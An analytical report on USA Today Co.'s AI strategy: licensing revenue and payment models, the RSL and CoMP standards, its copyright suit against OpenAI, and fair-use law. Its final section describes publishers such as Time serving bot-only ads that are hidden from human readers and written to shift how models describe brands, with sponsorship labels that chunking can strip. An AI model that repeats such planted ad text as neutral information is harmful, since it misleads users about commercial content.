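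The company has also postponed one of its main financial goals. In October 2025 and again in April 2026, it said it expected digital revenue to exceed half of its total revenue during 2026. In November it moved the date to 2027, as both Griffin and 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) report. Digital revenue was 48% of the total in the third quarter, up from 46.9% a year earlier. The share rose even though digital revenue fell 5.1%, because print and commercial revenue fell about 9%.

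To reach a 50% digital share in the third quarter, the company would have needed another $20.6 million in digital revenue, almost as much as the "digital other" line brought in. If digital other had matched its first-quarter result, the share would still have been 49.2%. One or two new licenses could help the company reach 50% sooner, but unless they are much larger than the existing ones, it will probably also need growth in advertising or subscriptions.

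### Four ways of paying

Under the simplest license, an AI company pays a flat fee for a set period and can use the material as often as the contract allows. The publisher knows what it will receive but gets nothing extra if its articles prove more useful than expected. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* identifies confidential agreements with major AI companies as the most visible tier of the licensing market. Because the terms are confidential, a publisher entering talks usually doesn't know what others were paid for similar material.

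An AI company can pay per crawl, each time its bot fetches a page, or per use, each time an article helps to produce an answer. The amounts can differ greatly, because the company can fetch a page once, store it and use it many times.

Suppose an answer engine's bot fetches the Harlan Falls Courier's story about the Mill Street bridge five times in a month, and the engine uses the story in 2,000 answers. At invented prices of one cent per crawl and a fifth of a cent per use, the Courier would earn 5 cents if paid per crawl and $4 if paid per use. But if the bot also collected 10,000 old articles that nobody asked about, payment per crawl would bring in another $100, while payment per use would add nothing. Payment per crawl therefore suits a publisher with a large archive that bots have not yet copied, while a publisher whose current reporting answers common questions is better off being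 paid per use.

Reformatting affects income differently under each payment method. With a flat fee, reformatting cannot raise the price until the contract is up for renewal. With payment per crawl, it could reduce income. If a feed shows that the bridge story has changed only twice, a bot might fetch the story two times instead of five. With payment per use, reformatting raises income only if it gets the article into more answers.

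Payment per use also requires a definition of use. In experiments by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main candidate pages for each answer and cited six or seven of them. If an AI company set aside one cent per answer and divided it equally among the retrieved pages, each would earn about 0.04 cents. If it paid only for cited pages, each cited page would earn about 0.15 cents and the rest would earn nothing. A publisher whose pages often inform answers without being linked would prefer payment for every retrieved page.

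The publisher also has trouble checking how often its content is used. It can see crawls in its own server logs, at least when the bot identifies itself, but use happens inside the AI company's systems. The publisher therefore has to rely on the company's reports or negotiate a right to audit them.

The market seems to be moving toward paying publishers when their content is used. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare stopped charging AI companies per crawl and began paying publishers per answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, also sees AI companies starting to pay for content that appears in answers, but argues that they should pay for the library behind those answers too.

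Such a fee makes economic sense. An answer engine benefits from having the Courier's articles available even in a month when nobody asks about Harlan Falls, and the newsroom has to pay its reporters before anyone knows which stories people will ask about. A contract could combine a fixed charge for access with a smaller payment for each use. The publisher would then carry less of the risk, and the buyer would still pay more for the articles its users need.

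### Paying by contribution

A fourth method pays each source according to an estimate of how much it improved the answer. Parallel, a company that supplies web search to AI agents, uses this method in its Index. Contributions are hard to estimate when sources overlap. If two newspapers report the same fact, either could have supplied it, so neither can claim all the credit.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard rule for dividing credit in such cases. Sources are added one at a time, and each source's credit is the improvement it makes when added, averaged over every possible order.

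Suppose that an answer without any sources is worth 0. With source A alone it is worth 0.6, with source B alone 0.5, and with both 0.8. There are two possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two credits add up to 0.8, the full value of the answer. Each source gets less credit than it would alone because the two partly repeat each other. If the AI company set aside one cent for the answer, A would receive 0.56 cents and B 0.44 cents.

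Outlets earn more for exclusive reporting under this rule. Suppose 12 outlets carry the same account of a presidential speech, and any one of them is enough for an answer worth 0.6. Only the first one added improves the answer, and each outlet is first in one twelfth of the possible orders, so each earns 0.6 ÷ 12, or 0.05. If only the Courier has reported on the bridge, and its story also gives an answer worth 0.6, the Courier earns the full 0.6, or 12 times as much per answer.

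Total income also depends on how many people ask. A million questions about the speech earn each outlet 50,000 points, while 200 questions about the bridge earn the Courier 120. Exclusive local reporting therefore earns more per answer but may earn far less in total, unless a publisher has a great deal of it. USA Today Co. is one of the few publishers that own at least 200 local titles. If 200 titles each had exclusive stories that answered 500 questions, together they would earn 60,000 points, more than a national newspaper earns from the speech.

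Payment by contribution can underpay the publisher that did the original reporting. If another website rewrites the Courier's exclusive and an answer engine finds both versions, the rule divides the credit equally, so the Courier would earn 0.3 instead of 0.6. To prevent this, a payment system would have to identify the original source, perhaps from publication dates and quotations.

Publishers could exploit the same feature. If USA Today Co. and one rival each published an equivalent story once, they would split the credit equally. But if USA Today Co. ran its story on 200 local sites and the system treated each copy as a separate source, the company would get 200 of the 201 shares. Newspaper groups often share stories among their titles for ordinary reasons, so a sensible system would count all the copies as one.

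Calculating the exact values also takes a lot of computation. The system has to estimate the answer's worth for every combination of sources, which means 128 estimates for seven sources and more than eight million for 23, so in practice it would test a sample. It would also need a way to score answers. The publisher would have to trust whoever did the scoring, whereas a flat fee is cruder but leaves much less to dispute.

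### Putting terms and prices on a page

Publishers use a robots.txt file to specify which pages bots may visit, but an ordinary one can't include a price. According to Briefly's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content licensing efforts*, an open standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers add licensing terms, permitted uses and royalties to the file, and ask for payment per crawl or per inference, meaning each time a model uses the material to produce an answer.

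The standard uses a fixed code so that every bot reads the terms in the same way. In plain words, the Courier's terms might be:

```
Covers:      all articles in the news section
Permitted:   search results and AI answers
Forbidden:   AI training
Payment:     0.2 cents for each use in an answer
License:     available from the RSL Collective
```

A bot can read the Courier's terms without lawyers having to meet. If its owner accepts the terms and obtains a license, the Courier's content delivery network can recognize the bot as licensed and let it in. A bot can also ignore the terms and scrape the page, as it can with an ordinary robots.txt file, so RSL works best alongside blocking.

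The RSL Collective negotiates for its member publishers. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* compares this to collective management in the arts, where a central organization licenses its members' work, collects the royalties and distributes them. Without such an organization, a few AI developers would have to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals. A newspaper with one reporter has little chance of getting a meeting with Meta, but a collective might negotiate for thousands of such papers at once.

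USA Today Co. has joined RSL, as have People Inc., Reddit, Vox Media and Yahoo. Membership is non-exclusive, so the company can still sign its own licenses. It gains less from a collective than a small publisher does, because it already has the staff and audience to negotiate alone. But RSL could bring in buyers too small to justify a separate contract, including some of the start-ups the company says it is talking to.

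CoMP (Content Monetization Protocols) is a related effort by IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for digital advertising. RSL is mainly for stating terms, while CoMP deals more with the transaction that follows. It is meant to let an AI system request and receive a publisher's text under agreed terms, while both sides keep records for billing. In the Courier's case, the RSL terms would give the price of an answer about the bridge, and a system like CoMP would deliver the story and record the sale.

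Both standards let a publisher state its payment terms in a form that machines can read, while markdown only makes the text easier to process. The terms are probably more important for a publisher that wants license income, but neither standard can make an AI company accept the price.

### Fewer large deals

Large deals seem to be getting harder to win. In October 2026, Pachal wrote that the big deals that OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and others had signed over the past few years "look like they're slowing down". In November, Reed acknowledged a broader slowdown but predicted one or two deals for his own company. The company has an interest in sounding optimistic about licensing, so his admission is more credible than his prediction.

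AI companies may still need news despite the slowdown. A buyer that can pay for individual uses has less reason to commit to a large fixed sum. Courts also affect what AI companies think they have to pay for. Licensing income could move from a few large contracts to many small payments, making it steadier but not necessarily larger.

Publishers currently have little power over those payments. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) describes a real market for material used in answers, with systems to handle the payments, where the buyers set the price. Data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content, but very little of that money reaches newsrooms. The estimate suggests that AI companies will pay for convenient access to text, and it shows how easily someone other than the publisher can sell it to them.

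Brookings is more hopeful, arguing that AI systems need a continuous supply of good human writing and will get worse if publishers can no longer afford to produce it. It concludes that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use. This is persuasive for publishers as a group, but a single publisher has little to bargain with except its exclusive stories.

### Does format win deals?

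Reed expects machine-readable pages to help the company sell licenses. Digiday's *Media Briefing: The case for and against markdown for AI bots* explains how this could work. If bots can extract an article more easily, answer engines may show it more often, and a publisher that appears often has more leverage in licensing talks.

Each step is plausible, but the first is the least certain for markdown, since experiments so far have not found that it reliably increases citations. More citations also may not give a publisher leverage, because a company whose answer engine already cites the publisher heavily without a license may see no reason to start paying. The publisher gains leverage only if it can withdraw its material, which again depends on blocking crawlers.

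The timing of the company's deals also counts against a large effect from reformatting. Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta all signed before the reported tests, so they evidently did not need the journalism in markdown first. The company's best quarter for digital other revenue ended in March, more than four months before Reed described the work to investors. Since then, the company has been reformatting while the market for large deals has slowed. This does not prove that reformatting fails, because the slowdown affects the whole industry and new contracts take time to negotiate.

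The buyer's savings on tokens also cannot justify a much higher price, because they are small for an AI company that already cleans web pages itself. A feed with reliable dates, corrections and places could be worth more, because the buyer cannot easily reconstruct that information if the page omits it.

In April, Reed said the company was also digitizing more of its very large archive. This may have a better chance of winning deals than converting articles to Markdown, which gives a buyer a neater copy of text that is already on the web. Digitizing a printed newspaper can produce text that no bot has been able to collect. A developer that wants decades of local reporting, for training or for answering questions about a town's history, would have to get it from someone who holds the pages. But libraries and commercial databases also hold copies of many old newspapers, and American copyright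 no longer protects articles published before 1931. Software that reads scanned pages also makes mistakes, especially with faded print and narrow columns.

Ameet Shah's view that reformatting suits a large publisher with unusual content fits the economics of licensing. If new templates and modular stories cost a publisher $300,000 a year, and it earns $6 million a year from payments for use, the work pays for itself once it increases those payments by 5%. A publisher that earns $60,000 from such payments would need six times that amount to break even. Unusual content helps because an AI company has fewer substitutes for it and a contribution-based system would credit it with more of each answer. USA Today Co. meets both conditions better than most newspaper groups, though much of its national coverage has many substitutes.

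Scott Messer is more skeptical. Digiday reports that he thinks building for agents should be a "highly qualified decision" and considers it pure cost if it brings no click, ad or check. Licenses do bring USA Today Co. checks, but the company already had licenses when it began the tests. Reformatting therefore answers his objection only if it brings in money that the company would not have received for the same articles in their old form.

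USA Today Co. could find out what the format is worth to buyers by quoting one price for access to its ordinary pages and a higher one for a structured feed with labeled places, dates and corrections. If Meta or a start-up paid the higher price, the company would know the format added at least that much value. If every buyer chose the cheaper version and cleaned up the pages itself, the company's editors could stop reformatting them.

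## The lawsuit against OpenAI and the price of a license

An AI company will pay less for USA Today Co.'s articles, however well they are formatted, if it can lawfully copy them for free. On October 8, 2026, USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated publishers sued OpenAI over such copying in federal court in New York. They allege that OpenAI copied "hundreds of thousands" of articles from 19 newspapers to train its models and used them to answer readers' questions. According to Editor and Publisher, they are seeking over $250 million, a jury trial, and an order requiring OpenAI to destroy every GPT model trained on their articles.

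### What the publishers allege

*USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that follows copyright suits for authors and their lawyers, summarizes the 79-page complaint. The publishers allege that WebText, a collection of web pages OpenAI used for training, included 83,266 entries from usatoday.com. They say more of their text reached GPT-3 and later models through WebText's successor, WebText2, and through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's large copy of the web. They also accuse OpenAI of training its models to summarize articles instead of linking to them.

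The complaint covers retrieval too. An exhibit contains answers in which, according to the publishers, GPT-5.6 retrieved and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press, the Tennessean and other titles. These recent examples may help the publishers with a legal deadline. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and federal courts in New York start counting when the owner discovered the copying or should have. ChatGPT was almost four years old in October, so OpenAI could argue that the publishers waited too long to sue over its oldest models.

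Another claim concerns copyright management information, such as bylines, titles and copyright notices. Federal law forbids anyone to remove this information knowing that the removal will help to enable or hide infringement. Newspapers in older suits against OpenAI say that the company designed its text extractors to strip it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Reformatting could strengthen future claims, because if a page lists its author and rights in a labeled block, an AI company will find it harder to explain their removal as a side effect of cleaning up the text. But if a publisher's own converter drops the byline, the publisher can hardly claim that OpenAI removed it.

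OpenAI had not responded to the complaint by October 17. Its statement on the New York Times' older suit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes OpenAI's models as "trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use."

The $250 million demand equals more than ten years of USA Today Co.'s AI income at its estimated recent rate of $5 million to $6 million a quarter, but it is modest by the standards of copyright law. Courts can award statutory damages, which don't require proof of a specific loss, of at least $750 per infringed work in most cases. At that minimum, $250 million would cover about 333,000 articles, which fits "hundreds of thousands", though the publishers may have calculated their figure differently.

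The demand for destruction is harder to assess. A developer can't delete articles from a trained model as it would from a database, so it might have to train a replacement. A judge could easily find such an order excessive when one publisher's articles were a tiny part of the training text. But even a small chance of one would give OpenAI a reason to settle.

### How the law supports the price

An AI company pays for a license because it may not lawfully take the text, or because it cannot easily get it. Leaving out legal fees and reputation, the most it should be willing to pay is roughly

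highest price = (chance of losing in court × damages) + cost of getting the text another way + value of better delivery

Suppose an AI company wants 1,000 articles from an invented newspaper, the Harlan Falls Courier. Scraping them would cost $500, and a clean feed from the publisher would save $1,500 of work. If the company sees a 10% chance of having to pay $750 per article for copying them without a license, its expected legal cost is $75,000, and the most it would pay for a license is $77,000. If a court then rules that the copying is lawful, that maximum falls to $2,000.

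The legal part of a license's price sets a minimum, because an AI company would pay it even for text it could already scrape. Blocking bots raises the part paid for access, and reformatting raises only the part paid for a more usable format. Both would matter more if AI companies won in court, because publishers could then charge only for access and format.

The floor depends on what counts as a work. For statutory damages, American law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a judge counted the Courier's 1,000 articles as 30 daily issues, the legal risk would fall from $75,000 to $2,250. The publishers in the older suits want damages for each article. OpenAI disputes this, along with the ownership and registration of millions of articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). To claim statutory damages, a publisher generally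 has to register its work before the infringement or soon after publication. Prompt registration may therefore raise the price of a license more than formatting articles in markdown.

Statutory damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work. The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries* describes another newspaper suit that cites this figure and seeks more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

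Without a credible legal threat, a publisher may get nothing for past training. Karen Rønde, who heads a Danish publishers' collective, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on Danish news, "but they will not pay for it." The collective announced a suit against OpenAI in February 2026.

### Fair use in training and retrieval

OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. On the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

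Training has the better claim to be transformative. The developer copies an article so that a model can learn patterns of language from it, and readers never see that copy. The U.S. Department of Justice made this argument on September 1 in a statement to the court hearing the older suits. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Matthew Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, explains that the department wants judges to consider training separately from anything a model later writes. He broadly agrees with the department but notes that the judge is free to ignore it. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department also warned that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage. The department may not speak for the whole government, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

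The newspapers reply that training shares the purpose of their articles, which is to deliver news to readers. They also say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to learn to generalize. This helps the newspapers in court, because unnecessary copying is harder to justify, but it hurts them in a negotiation, because a developer that can train without news has little reason to pay much for it. USA Today Co.'s complaint quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling it "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. Both can be true, since a developer may need copyrighted text in general without needing any particular newspaper.

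OpenAI also argues that its models rarely repeat articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 833,000. Most people don't ask ChatGPT for news, so the rate among conversations about news must be higher. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, and if each had one conversation, the same rate would produce about 1,200 reproductions a week. Even so, the figure supports OpenAI's view that the purpose of training is not to reproduce articles.

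Retrieval is harder to defend because ChatGPT uses the copied article to answer a reader's question about the same subject. Its answer about the Harlan Falls bridge serves the same purpose as the Courier's story and may save the reader from opening it. Copyright doesn't protect facts, however, so ChatGPT can state that the council voted 5-2. OpenAI's defense is much weaker if the answer closely follows the story's wording.

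The product also has to copy the page to read it. Two decisions by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, suggest when such copying may be legal. In 2015, the court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search service, because the short excerpts shown to users did not replace the books. In 2018, it ruled against TVEyes, a service that let clients search recorded television and watch clips of up to ten minutes, partly because TVEyes deprived Fox News of licensing revenue. An answer engine resembles Google's service if it shows a sentence and a link, but resembles TVEyes if it reproduces most of an article.

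The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached a similar conclusion in a brief that supports neither side. It considers training ChatGPT's models likely fair use, but says that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI accuses the newspapers of confusing training with ChatGPT's web browsing. That distinction strengthens OpenAI's case on training, but it also means that winning on training would not settle the case on retrieval. If USA Today Co. lost on training but won on retrieval, its claim for damages would suffer more than its future sales, because the company mainly wants to sell current news.

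### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' use of books in training was fair use, but both decisions contain exceptions that matter to publishers.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on books but did not excuse it for downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. The Rio Times reports in "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (November 2026) that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered roughly 480,000 books, at about $3,000 each. That price reflects how Anthropic got the books, and a settlement creates no precedent, so a newspaper can't expect $3,000 for an article it posted online for free. The ruling could help more with subscriber-only articles if an AI company bypassed the paywall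 to get them, which OpenAI says it did not do.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that training without permission would often be illegal. His concern was market dilution, in which AI-written works flood the market and reduce sales of human ones. The Justice Department and Sag reject this theory because copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. The theory also fits current news poorly, because a model can learn to write new romance novels from old ones but cannot learn the result of last night's vote from last year's Courier. Newspapers have a better chance of proving harm from retrieval, if they can show that answers replaced their protected wording and not just the facts.

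The Third Circuit's decision of September 29, 2026, is more favorable to publishers. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool, and the court ruled that this was not fair use. A newspaper could likewise argue that an answer engine uses the newspaper's reporting to build a rival source of news. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times notes, and OpenAI relies on that difference. The decision also does not bind courts in New York.

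The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the consolidated suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September, the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The news publishers alone claim rights to 10.8 million works. On November 24, the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that briefing in the authors' case was complete and that the court still had to schedule a hearing.

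The news publishers' own request covers only training. They discuss retrieval in opposing OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests, so winning on that point would probably lead to a trial. USA Today Co. filed in the same district, and a later Second Circuit decision would bind whichever judge hears its case. An appeal could take years, and in the meantime AI companies and publishers will have to agree on prices without knowing which side the law favors.

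### Can a license prove that copying does harm?

USA Today Co.'s existing AI licenses may help its case on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. If Meta pays for USA Today Co.'s articles and OpenAI takes them without paying, the company can argue that OpenAI cost it a license fee. More deals would strengthen that argument in future lawsuits, and winning a lawsuit would raise the price of later licenses.

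AI companies object that this reasoning is circular. OpenAI owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use, so the missing fee can't prove that the copying is not fair use. Otherwise every defendant would lose on this factor, because anyone who copies without permission could have paid for it. Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm.

The Second Circuit partly avoided the problem in 1994, in a case about Texaco scientists who had photocopied articles from research journals. It counted the publishers' lost licensing fees, but only for "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets." A practical system for selling photocopying licenses already existed. The courts therefore have to decide whether AI licensing is such a market, which depends partly on evidence from outside the dispute.

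Sag doubts that licensing is workable for AI training. He accepts that a market is developing for a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit, but thinks developers can't license the trillions of tokens they need. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation told Stein that training licenses are workable. Collective licensing could address Sag's objection, but the RSL Collective, which USA Today Co. has joined, had not yet activated its licensing plan when the Reuters Institute described it.

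Retrieval needs far fewer licenses than training, since an answer about a council vote may draw on a couple of dozen pages. Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity have already agreed to license news from USA Today Co., and publishers sold their articles to databases and other outlets long before chatbots existed. The circularity objection still applies, but a court has better reason to treat these sales as a real market.

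*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) also argues that a license bought for access, or to avoid litigation, does not establish a broader market for permission to copy. The more USA Today Co. promotes clean pages, reliable labels and fast delivery, the more easily OpenAI can argue that licensees pay for a service rather than for permission to copy. The company could reduce this risk by pricing the right to use the articles and the formatted feed separately in its contracts.

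### Suing OpenAI while selling to others

USA Today Co. is suing OpenAI while making its pages easier for AI systems to use, possibly because it is enforcing a single rule that AI companies may use its articles if they pay. It licenses articles to some companies, blocks most other bots that identify themselves, and accuses OpenAI of taking articles without permission. If OpenAI gets the same material free, paying licensees might see less reason to renew.

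Enforcement also has legal value. In the older suits, the newspapers deny giving OpenAI an implied license, citing their terms of use, their bot blocking and the suits themselves. They argue that copyright is not an "opt out" system, in which copying is allowed until the owner objects. A publisher that welcomed every bot and complained only later would be in a weaker position. It could therefore matter whether USA Today Co. was blocking OpenAI's search bot at the time of the GPT-5.6 examples.

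USA Today Co. may also be suing to press OpenAI for a settlement that includes a license. It sued two months after Reed presented machine-readable content to investors, while new deals were slow to arrive. It did not sue Microsoft, its partner in a licensing marketplace, though nearly 400 local newspapers sued both companies in June (Constantin, 2026, *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI*). OpenAI has accused the New York Times of a similar motive, saying the newspaper wants "an undeserved payday."

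Leaving Microsoft out of the suit fits both explanations, since a company that enforces its rights would also avoid suing a customer. The treatment of Perplexity fits both too. Bloomberg Law's *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity AI as Copyright War Rages On* (2025) reports that the two newspapers sued Perplexity in December 2025. Perplexity had signed a license with USA Today Co. five months earlier. For a publisher that sells licenses, enforcement and bargaining are largely the same activity, because the threat of a suit is part of the reason to buy a license.

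The terms of any settlement would reveal more than the suit itself. A payment only for past training would compensate USA Today Co. for old articles without giving it a new customer. If OpenAI also agreed to pay for current articles in ChatGPT's answers, USA Today Co. would gain another buyer for its machine-readable pages and the recurring income Reed has promised investors.

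## Showing advertisers' content to AI systems

USA Today Co. also hopes to make money by showing its advertisers' content to AI systems. In August, Chiles told Digiday that the company was working "within this quarter" to make branded and sponsored content visible to language models "as an advertiser value." Branded content is material that an advertiser pays for and a publisher presents in the style of its own articles. Chiles would not say how the product would work or who the company was offering it to.

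That quarter ended in September, and the company does not appear to have announced a product since. On the November investor call, Reed listed branded content that AI tools can discover among the company's advertising priorities, alongside video and known users, according to Griffin. A publisher's own staff usually sell branded content, and the company's directly sold advertising is growing again, so the plan fits the healthier part of its advertising business.

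The company could show advertisers' content to AI systems by making the sponsored articles that readers already see easier for bots to extract, or by putting ads in the machine version of a page, where no reader sees them. Chiles's description fits either approach. Time magazine has chosen the second, and its ads are the best-documented example. Davies (2026) reports in *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* that the Daily Mail is running about a dozen tests with brands before it launches an AI visibility product next year.

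### From an ad to an answer

Suppose that a credit union buys an ad in the machine version of the Harlan Falls Courier's story about the Mill Street bridge. The ad could reach a customer as follows:

1. The credit union approves a text that answers questions such as "Which banks in Harlan Falls have no ATM fees?"
2. An answer engine's bot requests the bridge story. The Courier's server recognizes the bot and sends markdown that contains both the story and the ad.
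3. The answer engine stores the page and cuts it into passages.
4. A week later, someone asks the answer engine about ATM fees in Harlan Falls. It retrieves a passage from the ad, along with passages from other websites.
5. The model names the credit union in its answer, or leaves it out.

The Courier can count the bot's visit in the second step. The last three steps happen inside the answer engine, where neither the newspaper nor the credit union can observe them.

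### Time's ads

Time began serving ads to AI agents on July 28, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Mobian, an advertising technology start-up, asks the major AI models dozens of questions to find out where they omit a brand or describe it unfavorably or inaccurately. It then generates an ad to correct those answers.

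Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that the client approves each ad as a PDF, much as it would ordinary branded content. Time sells one ad per markdown page at an undisclosed premium price. Advertisers can choose dates, subjects or franchises such as the Time100 lists, which attract surges of bots.

For *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested Time's pages under the names of different bots. When Lane used the names of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's bots, Time's server sent markdown from the same address where readers get HTML, and about a quarter of the markdown pages contained an ad. When Lane used the names of Google's and Bing's search crawlers, the server sent the readers' version. The developer Vincent Schmalbach got similar results, which The Register reproduced, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.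 Lane's bots were simulated, and some early results were misleading because Time's server turned away some requests from one of the testing programs. If Google's actual crawler also gets the readers' version, the ads have no direct route into Google's AI Overviews.

The ad appears between the headline and the article. Ally's ad contains tables of facts about the bank and seven questions with answers, then repeats the questions and answers as structured data. One of them is a question people might well ask ChatGPT: "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?"

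Lane found that on pages with ads, the ad made up 41% to 70% of the file. An AI company therefore has to process 1.7 to 3.3 times as much text as the article alone, which cancels part of the saving that markdown is supposed to bring.

Time has since held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers are launching campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Information. These meetings and campaigns are evidence of demand, but advertisers may buy a new format before anyone knows whether it works.

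### Tests of the ads

Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's co-founder and chief executive, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to open a Time page. Both returned information from the ad, which Goodhart told Digiday proved that AI agents see and interact with such ads. The test shows that both could read the ad. But Goodhart told them which page to open, whereas someone who wants a bank without ATM fees will not mention Time. The test therefore skipped the search and selection that normally decide which pages an answer uses.

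Oasy, an Amsterdam start-up that sells ads for bots, has tried them in both markdown and HTML. Its co-founder Choy Travers said that using markdown had not yet changed advertisers' results. This does not show whether ads for bots work at all. The finding suits Oasy's business, which inserts ads into the HTML of publishers' pages.

Mobian measures Time's campaigns by asking AI search engines the questions that appear in an ad and scoring how visibly, favorably and accurately the answers describe the brand. Ally's score could also improve because of changes to the bank's own website, other news about it or a new version of the model. To test for this, Mobian and the bank could write 20 questions, put a random ten in the ad and track the scores for all 20. If the scores improved only for those ten, the ad would be the likely cause.

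Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, argues that an ad shown to an AI agent may be worth more than one shown to a person, because the agent retains it. He told The Media Copilot that AI products send readers to some Time articles more often than they cite them, so the models must be storing the text. A simpler explanation is that the citations are undercounted. Publishers often estimate citations from a sample of questions but count referrals from all users, so the sample could easily miss many of the answers that sent readers to Time.

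Answer engines store pages in their indexes, so an ad could remain there after a campaign ends. This would give the advertiser extra exposure, but answer engines could also keep showing a bank's interest rate after the bank had changed it.

### Does a bot's visit count as an impression?

In digital advertising, an impression is meant to show that a person had a chance to see an ad. The Media Rating Council, which sets standards for audience measurement in the United States, requires known bots to be filtered out of the count. In Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web for AI*, Scott Messer asks whether a visit from an AI agent would be valid traffic under those standards, and doubts that ads can influence a bot.

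Advertisers already have reason to be wary. Adalytics, an advertising research firm, found that ordinary ads from thousands of brands were being served to bots in data centers, including some that identified themselves as bots. Time's customers, by contrast, know they are paying to reach bots. USA Today Co. could also sell bot visits honestly if it excluded them from the audience figures it gives other advertisers.

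Digiday points out that a bot can download an ad that the model never uses, so even an accurate count of visits is a poor measure of what the advertiser gets. *The next ad market may be built for machines*, in Fast Company Middle East, describes the advertiser as buying "a possibility", with no guarantee that the message will appear anywhere.

Some vendors try to track what happens after a bot reads an ad. Lane found that Time's ads carry a new identification number at each request, and that their links pass this number along on the way to Ally's website. If an answer includes the link and someone clicks it, the click can be traced to a particular bot visit. OpenAds, another start-up, proposes a unique discount code that the model could pass on to a shopper. Both methods miss people who read a recommendation and later go to the advertiser on their own. Some of the sales made with a code may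 also be due to the discount itself.

Travers compares the ads to a billboard on a motorway, because people see it but no one can prove that it led them to buy something. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, is drafting a framework for crediting sales to ads aimed at AI agents. Steven Liss, a co-founder of OpenAds, expects advertisers to spend only experimental budgets until they can connect the ads to sales.

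### Labels and disclosure

Time puts a "sponsored content" label at the top of each ad and names the advertiser. Lane objects that the label can get lost when an answer engine cuts the page into passages. The Project Management Institute's ad is about 20 KB long. If an engine divided it into ten equal passages, only the first would include the label, and the other nine would look like text from Time.

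Oasy tries to prevent this by keeping the message and its disclosure together in one short passage. That makes them harder to separate, but the model can still drop the disclosure when it writes the answer. Travers told The Media Copilot that the AI company would then be responsible.

Under American disclosure rules, publishers and advertisers may still be responsible when an AI answer omits an ad's label. The Federal Trade Commission considers an ad deceptive if its format misleads consumers about its commercial nature, even if every claim in it is true. In its guidance on native advertising (ads that resemble the surrounding content), the commission also tells advertisers to keep disclosures in place when others republish an ad, for example in search results. It wrote this guidance in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is unsettled how the guidance applies to a paraphrase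 in an AI answer. Still, a publisher that knows answer engines drop its labels would have trouble arguing that the label on the machine page was enough.

If AI products had to show every disclosure from their sources, nearly all shopping answers would carry a label, which could make labels meaningless. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, cites a study of product recommendations in which 86% of AI answers used at least one page with a commercial disclosure. Many of these pages earn affiliate commissions. Pachal compares the AI to a hired researcher, who should take sponsorship into account without handing over every labeled brochure.

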